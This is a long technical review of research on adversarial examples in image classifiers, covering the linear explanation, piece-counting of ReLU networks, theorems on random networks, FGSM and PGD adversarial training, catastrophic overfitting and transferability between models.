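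"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used an ensemble of twelve networks to test whether adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks, which averaging would remove. The networks differed only in the random numbers used in training. Perturbations computed against the whole ensemble fooled it 91.1% of the time, and those computed against a single member fooled it 87.9% of the time. The weakness is therefore not an accident of one training run. But the result doesn't especially support the linear explanation, because all twelve networks had the same design and training data and could equally well have shared a nonlinear flaw.

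Another experiment tests the linear explanation more directly, using random noise. A linear model's score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so the model should be confident even about inputs unlike that data. Goodfellow and colleagues drew 10,000 noise vectors, with many values outside the range of a real image, and counted any class probability above 50% as an error. The maxout network made an error on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression made an error on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none.

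Part of the maxout network's failure comes from the softmax function, which forces the ten probabilities to add up to one even when the input is not a digit. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with ten independent sigmoids, the error rate fell to 68%. That is still high, so these networks do seem to be overconfident far from the data. It is less clear whether this overconfidence also explains errors very close to the data.

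### Counting the linear pieces

Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the ten logits of a maxout network for one handwritten 4, varying ε from negative to positive values while keeping the perturbation's direction fixed. The logits follow visibly straight segments and become extreme at both ends. The network classifies the image as a 4 only in a limited range around the original, and the wrong classifications persist over a wide range of ε beyond it. This is good evidence against the idea that adversarial examples occur only in tiny pockets of input space.

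The plot is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks. A maxout network consists entirely of weighted sums and maximums, so its logits must be piecewise linear along any straight line. The plot could only show whether the pieces are long, and with one digit at that scale, it could easily hide small bends.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced ExactLine, an algorithm that can be used to count the linear pieces exactly. Along a straight line between two images, a ReLU network is linear until the input to one of its units crosses zero. If a first-layer unit receives −1 at one end of the line and 2 at the other, its input crosses zero a third of the way along. ExactLine finds all the crossings in the first layer and cuts the line there. It then does the same to each segment in every later layer.

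They applied it to networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using lines from test images to their FGSM versions in cases where the attack had changed the network's answer. The line between the two images crossed many linear pieces, whereas the researchers took the linear explanation to assume that both images lie in the same one. It also crossed more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction. On one of the two datasets, the median ratio of the first count to the second was 1.36 for normally trained networks, although it was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the images.

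Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial examples are associated with unusually nonlinear directions, but the ratio has a more ordinary explanation. A random direction barely changes the weighted sums inside a network, as in a linear model. The FGSM direction changes the output a great deal, so it presumably changes many of those sums too, and more units cross zero over the same distance. If the FGSM direction changes the output of these networks by anything like 28 times as much as a random direction does, as in a linear model with 784 inputs, then 1.36 times as many pieces is a small increase, and the network bends less along the FGSM direction for each unit of change in its output.

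The number of pieces is also a poor measure of how sharply the function bends at each boundary. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the linear explanation requires only a reasonably constant gradient, not a single piece. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every piece along the line, weighting each piece by its length. The mean error was over 250%, and they conclude that the tangent plane is a poor approximation.

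### Three meanings of "linear"

A defender of the linear explanation might make any of three claims. The strictest is that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same linear region. A looser claim is that they may lie in different regions, but the gradient is nearly constant between them. The loosest is that the gradient may change considerably, as long as its component along the step stays positive on average.

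FGSM needs only the loosest claim, with the added condition that the average is large enough. With two classes, let F be the lead of the wrong class's logit over the right one's, which is negative at first. Let g(t) be the gradient of F after a fraction t of the step, and let s be the vector of signs of g(0), which are also the signs of the loss gradient. Then

F(x + εs) = F(x) + ε × (average of s·g(t) along the step).

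This equation is exact for any standard network, however nonlinear it is. The attack succeeds whenever the second term exceeds the correct class's original lead. Within a single linear region, the average is ‖g(0)‖₁, as in a linear model. A nearly constant gradient gives nearly the same value.

Sotoudeh and Thakur refute the single-region claim for the networks they tested. Their 250% figure is also strong evidence against a nearly constant gradient. But it gives almost no information about the gradient's average component along the step, because the same error can occur with very different outcomes.

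Suppose we measure the error as the length of the change in the gradient divided by the gradient's original length. If the gradient becomes −1.5 times its original value, the error is 250%, and continuing along the step now weakens the attack. A change of the same length in a random direction gives the same error but has little effect on the attack because, as with random noise, changes unrelated to the signs mostly cancel. With 784 inputs and normally distributed gradient entries, such a change typically alters s·g by only about 11%. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the figure is less than 6%.

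The networks in the test cannot have behaved like the first case for the whole step. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose images on which FGSM had succeeded, so the wrong class must have gained on the right one between the two ends of the line. The test did not measure what fraction of the predicted gain occurred, which is the average of s·g(t) divided by ‖g(0)‖₁.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a network can have many linear pieces and still have a fairly orderly gradient. Integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's answer, requires the average gradient along a line from a black image to a photograph. On three CIFAR-10 networks, computing it exactly took roughly 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on average. Between about 140 and 270 evenly spaced samples came within 5% of the exact result, excluding some difficult images. Much of the variation from piece to piece must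 therefore be small or cancel out. But one sample would not have been enough, and FGSM takes only one, though over a much shorter line.

Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", but the evidence supports only a weaker thesis. The success of FGSM shows that the slope at an image is a useful guide to what happens some distance away. Many strongly curved functions also have that property, so the attack's success rate alone cannot establish that linearity makes networks vulnerable.

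### Theorems about random networks

Mathematicians have proved something close to the original claim for networks with random weights. The argument starts with a linear function f(x) = w·x of d inputs, where w points in a random direction. A random direction is almost perpendicular to any given image, so |f(x)| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Moving x along the gradient, which is w, changes the output by ‖w‖ per unit of distance. A perturbation with a 2-norm of about ‖x‖/√d is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output, which serves as the label. That is 3.6% of the length of the image vector for an MNIST digit and 0.5% for the face photograph with 37,632 values.

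*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first theorem extending this to deep ReLU networks. It assumes that every layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost all choices of weights and almost any input, following the gradient in very small steps flips the sign of the network's output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds for any distribution of images, whereas earlier theorems derived adversarial examples from the geometry of the data and applied to every classifier. Daniely and Schacham point out that people classify pictures without being fooled in this way, so the more interesting cases are those in which a robust classifier exists but the network isn't robust.

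Their proof shows that the gradient never becomes short within a certain distance of x, without requiring it to be constant. A small movement switches off only a few of the active units, and the weights of the remaining ones still carry changes through to the output. An attacker who keeps following the gradient therefore makes steady progress, even if its direction changes. The proof does not show whether a single step, as in FGSM, is enough.

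Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that it is for networks with one hidden layer. Their network computes

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗψ(wₗ·x),

where k is the number of hidden units and ψ is the function that each unit applies. The weight vectors wₗ are random with a length of about 1, and each aₗ is +1 or −1 by coin toss. The input is scaled to have length √d. For a smooth ψ, the proof rests on the sizes of a few quantities:

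- The output f(x) is at most of order 1, because the random signs make the k terms largely cancel.
- The gradient has a length of order 1.
- Over a distance R, the gradient changes by at most about R/√d, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

An attacker needs to move the input only a distance of order 1 to change an output of order 1. Over that distance the gradient changes by about 1/√d, which is negligible when d is large. The attacker never has to move the input a distance comparable to its own length, √d, over which the function may be very complicated.

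ReLU networks need a separate argument, because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues bound how many units can switch during a short movement and show that the combined jumps are small compared with the gradient. A line can therefore cross many linear pieces while the gradient stays almost constant, so Sotoudeh and Thakur's count of pieces is weaker evidence against the linear explanation than their measurement of the gradient.

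For ReLU networks, the theorem requires the hidden layer to be somewhat wider than the input but not exponentially wide. Bubeck and colleagues also simulated networks with one hidden layer and found that, with d and k above 50, a single gradient step of limited size flipped the network's output for every input they sampled. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were wide enough.

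### One direction for every input

In a random two-layer ReLU network, the attacker does not even need to compute a gradient for each image. Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along the fixed direction Σ aₗwₗ would also work. The reason is easy to see if the ReLU is split into two parts, max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. With v = (1/√k) Σ aₗwₗ, the network becomes

f(x) = ½ v·x + (1/(2√k)) Σ aₗ|wₗ·x|.

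The first term is a linear classifier with weights v/2. The second term has the same value for x and −x, and its gradient is nearly at right angles to v at a typical input. Moving the input against v therefore lowers the first term and barely changes the second. The network's gradient at a typical input sums the contributions of the active half of the units, while v sums the contributions of all of them, and the angle between the two is about 45 degrees. A random ReLU network of this kind therefore contains a linear classifier, and one perturbation, added or subtracted as needed, can fool the network on most inputs.

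Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, found a related pattern in one-step perturbations for many images, giving each perturbation the label of the image it was made for. They proved that, in a wide enough random two-layer network, a linear classifier can predict the label from the perturbation alone, and that the direction v separates the perturbations by label. The perturbations share a component whose sign depends on the label, even though they look like static.

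### Deeper and wider networks

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is vastly wider than another. They showed that these networks are very close to linear in a large ball around the input. The narrowest layer up to a given point is important in the proof because it limits the number of independent directions in which a ball of inputs can spread, and so how many patterns of switching the proof has to control.

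However, Bartlett and colleagues also show that when the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network may compute an almost constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples because it gives nearly the same output for every input. Robustness is therefore not valuable in itself, since a classifier also has to tell its inputs apart.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader range of activation functions. They did this by proving only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient direction, in which the attacker moves, rather than throughout a region.

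This direction is hard to analyze because it depends on the network's own random weights. In the two-layer case, the gradient at x depends on the hidden units' inputs at x, which reveal the weights only in the direction of x. The weights in all other directions are still random, so Montanari and Wu can treat them as freshly drawn and calculate how the output changes after the step. Their result fits FGSM well, because a one-step attack chooses its direction using only the gradient at x.

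All these theorems measure perturbations by the 2-norm and step along the gradient, whereas FGSM uses the max norm and the signs of the gradient. A more serious limitation is that the theorems concern random networks, which have not learned anything. A random network's output is small compared with its gradient because its weights have no relation to the image, and training is meant to create that relation. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training.

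### What training changes

Training may not remove all the randomness of the initial weights. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study a network with m hidden units and train only its first layer. The training data all lie in a linear subspace of pixel space, leaving ℓ of the d directions unused. The weights in the unused directions keep their random starting values throughout training, as they do in a linear model trained on images enlarged by copying pixels.

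As a result, if k of the m units are active at an image, the part of the gradient that points away from the data almost certainly has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)), provided ℓ is not small. When half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this lower bound is about 0.35, however well the network has learned its task. Under stronger conditions, Melamed and colleagues prove that a small perturbation in the unused directions changes the network's answer, and that the same perturbation works for many images.

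The assumption about the data is roughly true of real images. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 possible directions account for 95% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 do. The remaining variance matters because even a little variance in a direction allows training to change the weights. The stronger theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). With natural logarithms and 784 inputs, the theorem applies only to networks with at most three hidden units. The proof therefore covers a narrow range of cases, though the mechanism itself is more convincing.

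Consistent with this mechanism, Melamed and colleagues show that starting with smaller weights or penalizing their squared size makes the network more robust in the unused directions.

An earlier theorem by Vardi and colleagues, which Melamed and colleagues discuss, shows that small perturbations flip the answers of two-layer ReLU networks on their training examples when the networks are trained until they converge. The theorem does not rely on leftover randomness, but it requires the training examples to be nearly orthogonal, and Montanari and Wu put the limit on their number at √d. For images the size of MNIST digits, that is 28 examples, while the MNIST training set has 60,000.

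Experiments suggest that trained networks keep only some of the simple structure. Zhang and colleagues proved that one-step perturbations remain linearly separable while the weights stay close to their starting values. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a small learning rate, the perturbations were still almost perfectly separable. A large learning rate, which moves the weights further, made them less separable, but a linear classifier could still sort them far more accurately than the photographs themselves.

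Daniely and Schacham tested the predicted distance on trained networks of two to eight layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, that classified digits as even or odd. The images were scaled to length 28, so ‖x‖/√d was exactly 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found adversarial examples at a distance of a few units. The theory for random networks therefore gives the right order of magnitude for these trained networks too. But the distance alone isn't enough to tell whether the vulnerability was left over from the random initialization or came from what the networks had learned.

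## What adversarial training shows about linearity

According to the linear explanation, networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. If so, networks that resist adversarial examples should be more nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues expected that building such networks would require better optimisation methods, because strongly nonlinear models are hard to train. They also introduced a form of adversarial training that takes little compute, so researchers could train networks to resist adversarial examples and then check whether they had become more nonlinear.

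### Training on one-step attacks

The method trains a network on each image and its FGSM version together, minimising

αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

Goodfellow and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the two losses equal weight, and did not tune it. Each training step computes new perturbations from the network's current parameters.

Adversarial training improved accuracy even on unaltered MNIST digits. A maxout network's error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted slightly under ordinary training and had an error rate of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs.

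Adversarial training cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, so the improvement depended on the direction of the perturbations, as the linear explanation predicts.

Digits altered to fool an ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than digits altered using the adversarially trained network's own gradients. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker who has a network's gradients should do at least as well as one who has to use another network's. The gap was small here but turned out to be much larger on ImageNet.

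### Why one step is not enough

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + η, y) ].

The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low (the outer minimum). FGSM solves the inner problem exactly for logistic regression, but no efficient exact method is known for deep networks, so training has to use an approximation.

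The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small FGSM steps of size a and recomputes the gradient after each one:

η ← clip(η + a·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε).

The clipping keeps the change to every pixel within the budget. Madry and colleagues found that training on PGD examples produces networks that resist PGD. The drawback is the extra computation, since each attack step needs its own gradient.

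FGSM takes much less computation, but it can fail as a training method because the parameters θ affect the attack as well as the loss. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training against a one-step attack can succeed in two ways. The network may become resistant to every perturbation within the budget, or its loss surface may bend so sharply near each image that the gradient there no longer leads to the damaging perturbations, which still exist. Researchers call the second outcome gradient masking.

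Suppose the loss rises from the original image, peaks halfway along the FGSM step and falls again by the end. FGSM takes the whole step at once and ends where the loss is low, while an attack with smaller steps can stop near the peak. Training on FGSM examples does not remove the peak, because it lowers the loss only at the two ends.

This is roughly what happened on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a deep image classifier, against a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network rates least likely. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness steps, adversarial training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%, not far below the 77.6% on clean images. Under a multi-step version of the attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for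 an ordinary network.

One network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM itself classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of FGSM images at a budget of 8 brightness steps. They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to choose its direction, and they think a single step leaves a pattern simple enough for the network to recognise, which reveals the label. Label leaking also occurred with the MNIST network from the original experiments, but on at most 79 of 10,000 images, far too few to explain its improvement.

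*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that did not use the true label, so leaked labels cannot be the whole explanation. It suggests that the gradient partly reverses between the clean image and its FGSM version, so that continuing in the original direction lowers the loss. In the earlier formula, this means that s·g(t), the gradient's component along the step, turns negative partway through the step.

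Tramèr and colleagues then measured the loss gradient of the adversarially trained Inception v3. Its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so the loss surface had not become flat near the images. But the gradient had become much less useful to an attacker. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

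Using half the perturbation budget for a random step before computing the gradient raised the network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random step raised it only to 58.3%, so for this network a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the original image. Perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v4 fooled the network 36.3% of the time, almost ten points more often than one-step perturbations computed on the network itself.

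The random step also strengthened the attack on the ordinary Inception v3, raising its error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%. So even without adversarial training, the gradient at an image is not the best available guide to the loss surface around it. This is further evidence against the claim that gradients are nearly constant within the perturbation budget.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not distort. For one version of Inception v3, the highest error rate across the transferred attacks they tried fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. The network still had little resistance to white-box attacks that used several steps or a random start.

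### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) partly revived FGSM training in *Fast is better than free* by starting each training perturbation from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
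|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

The zeros arise because the network gains some robustness early in training but then loses all of it within about one epoch (one pass through the training data). Wong and colleagues named this sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting.

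Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that the collapse coincides with a loss of local linearity. They measured gradient alignment, which is the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, the collapse came around epoch 23:

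| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0% |

Until then, the average loss under multi-step PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under single-step FGSM. The network then became far more nonlinear and, as expected from the 2015 paper, far better at resisting FGSM, but it lost all resistance to a stronger attack.

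Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the collapse does not require a deep network by reproducing it in one with a single convolutional layer of four filters. Each filter is a small pattern of weights that the network applies all over the image. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel-level noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many of its ReLUs on or off and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find any filter with this effect in deep networks.

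It is less clear why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to change pixels by exactly ε during training, and accuracy under attack barely changed (50.64% against 50.48%). They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate closer to the image. With the recommended settings, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255 instead of 8/255. When training stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35%, close to the 45.60% reached with a random start.

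*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit of a random start to the model's ability to recover from collapse. In its experiments, a model trained using FGSM without a random start stayed robust over a long run if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. Both accounts may be partly right, but a random start does not reliably prevent collapse. It failed at a budget of 10/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, and in those of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) it only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

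Andriushchenko and Flammarion's solution, GradAlign, adds a penalty for poor gradient alignment to FGSM training. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even over 200 epochs, though training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Since the penalty works by keeping the network locally linear, its success is strong evidence that the loss of linearity causes the collapse. On ImageNet, however, FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, even without the penalty.

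### Robust networks are more linear near images

Networks that withstand multi-step attacks also turn out to be more linear near their images than networks that withstand only one step. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest gap between the loss and its tangent plane anywhere within the budget:

γ = max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of |J(θ, x + η, y) − J(θ, x, y) − η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)|.

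On CIFAR-10, γ was on the order of 10 for networks trained with one or two attack steps and on the order of 0.1 for those trained with four or more.

Sotoudeh and Thakur saw a similar pattern when they counted linear pieces. Networks trained with PGD, and especially with DiffAI, a method designed to make robustness provable, had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance than ordinary networks. They leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or something else causes both. Low steepness could cause both. If the weighted sums inside a robust network change less as the image changes, fewer units will cross zero.

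Kurakin and colleagues came closer to testing the original prediction by replacing the ReLUs in their ImageNet network with more nonlinear units, including the S-shaped tanh and a function whose output falls back towards zero for large inputs. Tanh and the most strongly curved version of the other function lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points on clean images and by 10 to 20 points on one-step adversarial images. But every replacement improved accuracy on some multi-step adversarial images. This supports the prediction a little, although gradient masking could produce the same improvement.

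### Straight and steep are different things

It may seem contradictory that linearity makes networks vulnerable and yet robust networks are more linear. But a function can be straight without being steep. Qin and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two properties:

|J(θ, x + η, y) − J(θ, x, y)| ≤ |η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)| + γ.

The first term on the right is the change in loss under a linear approximation. Its maximum within the budget is ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁, which measures how steep the loss is. The second term, γ, measures how far the loss departs from that approximation. A network is safe if both terms are small. The linear explanation concerns networks with a large first term, while gradient masking produces a large second term.

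By the same definitions, FGSM raises the loss by at least ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁ − γ. If a network is robust, so that its loss stays low under FGSM, and γ is small, then ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁ must also be small. Multi-step training therefore has to reduce the L1 norm of the gradient, much as adversarial training of logistic regression reduces the sum of the absolute weights.

The 2015 prediction is therefore right about the need for nonlinearity, but only over distances longer than the attack's budget. A robust network has to be nearly flat around each image and still change its answer somewhere between images of different classes, which no linear classifier can do. Within the budget, robust training makes networks straighter and less steep. It does this with ordinary units, so resistance did not require a new family of models.

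Qin and colleagues turned their bound into a training method by adding the penalty λγ + μ|η·∇ₓJ| to the ordinary loss. Here η is the perturbation at which the tangent plane's error is largest, and λ and μ weight the two terms. On most of their data the γ term was enough by itself, which might suggest that straightness alone protects a network.

Another explanation is that penalising γ also penalises steepness, because γ measures the straightness of the loss, not of the logits. In the earlier worked example, where a linear classifier's score fell from 4.9 to −4.9, the gap between the loss and its tangent plane was about 4.8. If the classifier had the same initial score but were only a tenth as steep, the same attack would lower its score by 0.98 and the gap would be about 0.005.

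Gradient alignment, by contrast, does not measure steepness. A linear classifier with two classes has perfect alignment however steep it is, yet FGSM fooled the logistic regression model on 99% of its digits. GradAlign works because it is combined with adversarial training. Alignment keeps FGSM's perturbations accurate, and training on them lowers the slope.

### How robust the networks became

There is good evidence that PGD training mostly makes networks more robust, rather than just hiding the damaging perturbations as gradient masking does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that other researchers had formally verified the robustness of small adversarially trained networks, and that attackers in public challenges had failed to break larger ones. But measured robustness still depends on the attack. Qin and colleagues tested networks of one architecture on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.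 Accuracy after standard adversarial training was 57.94% under a weak attack and 49.79% under their strongest. Training with their penalty instead gave 56.44% and 52.81%, so standard training looked better under the weak attack but was less accurate under the strongest.

Adversarial training took longer to succeed on ImageNet because of the computation involved. Kurakin and colleagues had gained nothing from multi-step training there. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported what it called the first PGD training at that scale, using 53 machines with one graphics processor each. A year later, Qin and colleagues reported 47% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 on 1,000 test images. Their training was five times faster than standard adversarial training.

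Qin and colleagues presented the ImageNet figure as a new record and the 52.81% on CIFAR-10 as matching the best result at the time. Both results date from 2019 and do not cover later defences. On CIFAR-10, the same network classified 86.28% of unaltered photographs correctly, so changes of at most eight brightness steps per value still lowered its accuracy by about 33 percentage points.

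## Why an adversarial example for one classifier fools another

Suppose a surrogate model f and an attacked model h both correctly label an image x as y. An attacker finds a perturbation η for which f(x + η) ≠ y. The adversarial example x + η transfers if h(x + η) ≠ y too. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) count only images that both models label correctly without the perturbation, because otherwise the attacked model's ordinary mistakes would be counted as transfer.

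This definition counts any mistake by h. In practice the two models often make the same mistake, h(x + η) = f(x + η), which needs a separate explanation. If h's mistakes on MNIST were spread evenly at random over the nine wrong digits, h would match f's wrong answer only 11% of the time.

### The 2015 answer

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that two models err on the same adversarial example because such examples occupy broad regions of input space. If a model is nearly linear, a perturbation in direction η will fool it as long as η has a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss and the perturbation's size, ε, is large enough. Half of all directions have a positive dot product with any given gradient, so an input that fools one model has a fair chance of fooling another.

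Transfer depends mainly on whether ε is large enough. Suppose h is linear and its boundary is a distance D from the image. If the weight vectors of f and h form an angle φ, an attacker who moves along f's weights reaches h's boundary after a distance of D/cos φ. At 60 degrees, that is 2D. For two unrelated weight vectors with 784 entries, cos φ is typically about 1/28 in size, so even if the dot product is positive, the attacker would have to go about 28D. Small perturbations therefore transfer only if the regions are broad and the two models' gradients are fairly well aligned.

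Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why the models agree on the wrong class would account for this alignment. They propose that neural networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. This linear classifier has about the same weights whichever part of the data it learns from, because learning algorithms generalise. If f and h both resemble it, a step that pushes f towards a particular wrong class will push h towards the same class.

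Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits on a deep maxout network and giving them to two shallow models, softmax regression and an RBF network. On the digits that the maxout network got wrong, softmax regression gave the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. The researchers warn that these two numbers are largely due to differing error rates. A model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to agree with another model's mistakes. When they counted only digits that both the maxout network and the shallow model got wrong, softmax regression gave the same class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

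Dividing the first pair of figures by the second gives each model's error rate on the examples the maxout network misclassified, which must have been about 65% for softmax regression and 29% for the RBF network. The original gap therefore came more from the RBF network's resistance to these examples than from its assigning different classes when it erred.

The RBF network is also an imperfect example of a nonlinear model. If it measures distance in the same way for every class, it ranks highest the class whose template is nearest to the image. For two templates μ₁ and μ₂,

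‖x − μ₂‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖² = 2x·(μ₁ − μ₂) + constant,

which is linear in x. The network's confidence would then be highly nonlinear, but its choice between classes would not be. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves infer a "strong linear component" from the fact that the RBF network matched softmax regression's class 53.6% of the time. Another possible reason is that some digits look alike, so that any competent classifier is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0. A control with strongly curved boundaries between the classes would have helped to separate these explanations.

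The 84.6% agreement is still impressive, because it is between a deep network and a model with no hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer. They say their hypothesis does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all the mistakes that other models share with it.

### Counting shared directions

Tramèr, Goodfellow and colleagues tried to measure how broad the adversarial regions are. For each image, they looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations that fool the surrogate as they could find, then counted how many of these also fool the attacked model.

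Suppose the loss must rise by γ for the surrogate to err, and each perturbation has a 2-norm of ε. If the loss follows its tangent plane, each perturbation must have a cosine of at least

α = γ / (ε‖∇ₓJ‖₂)

with the gradient. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/α² such perturbations can exist. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this number is attainable, up to rounding and the number of pixels. If a step along the gradient would succeed with a fifth of the budget, α is 1/5 and there are 25 perpendicular directions that work.

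With two fully connected MNIST networks and a 2-norm budget of 5, the search found an average of 44.28 directions per image, of which 24.87 transferred. Random perturbations from the space these directions span fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the attacked model 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, the search found only 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 transferred. These perturbations are large, since a 2-norm of 5 corresponds to a typical change of about 46 brightness steps per pixel.

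The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions also depends on the perturbation budget ε. By the formula, doubling ε would quadruple the number of directions, up to the number of pixels. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in single networks, where the distance to the boundary grows as a subspace gains dimensions, with the largest increases over the first few. The share of directions that transfer is more informative about two models' similarity than the number. That share was 56% for the fully connected pair and 15% for the convolutional pair.

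### How close the boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues also directly compared the decision boundaries of logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network. From each test image, they moved in a straight line until each model's answer changed, then measured the distance between the points where the answers changed. They repeated this in an adversarial direction, in a random direction, and towards the nearest test image of another class.

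For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image, in all three kinds of direction. In the direction of another class, the logistic regression boundary was about 4 units from the image, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from that boundary. The main exception was the SVM, whose adversarial directions led to much larger gaps, probably because of how it handled multiple classes.

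In one comparison of two neural networks, the surrogate's decision boundary was on average 1.64 units from the input in the adversarial direction, and the attacked network's boundary was 0.32 units from the surrogate's. An attacker who goes about 20% further than needed to fool the surrogate should therefore often fool both. This fits the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, who found that their smallest perturbations transferred poorly until enlarged. Adversarial training of the attacked network widened the gap between the boundaries to 0.63 units, still far too small to stop a perturbation of length 5.

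These measurements support the idea that models trained on the same task learn similar functions, but they don't show that the functions are similar *because* they are linear. Another of the group's experiments bears more closely on the reference classifier. It used a perturbation computed without any model, which moves each 3 towards the average 7 and each 7 towards the average 3. At a 2-norm of 4, it had these effects:

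| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

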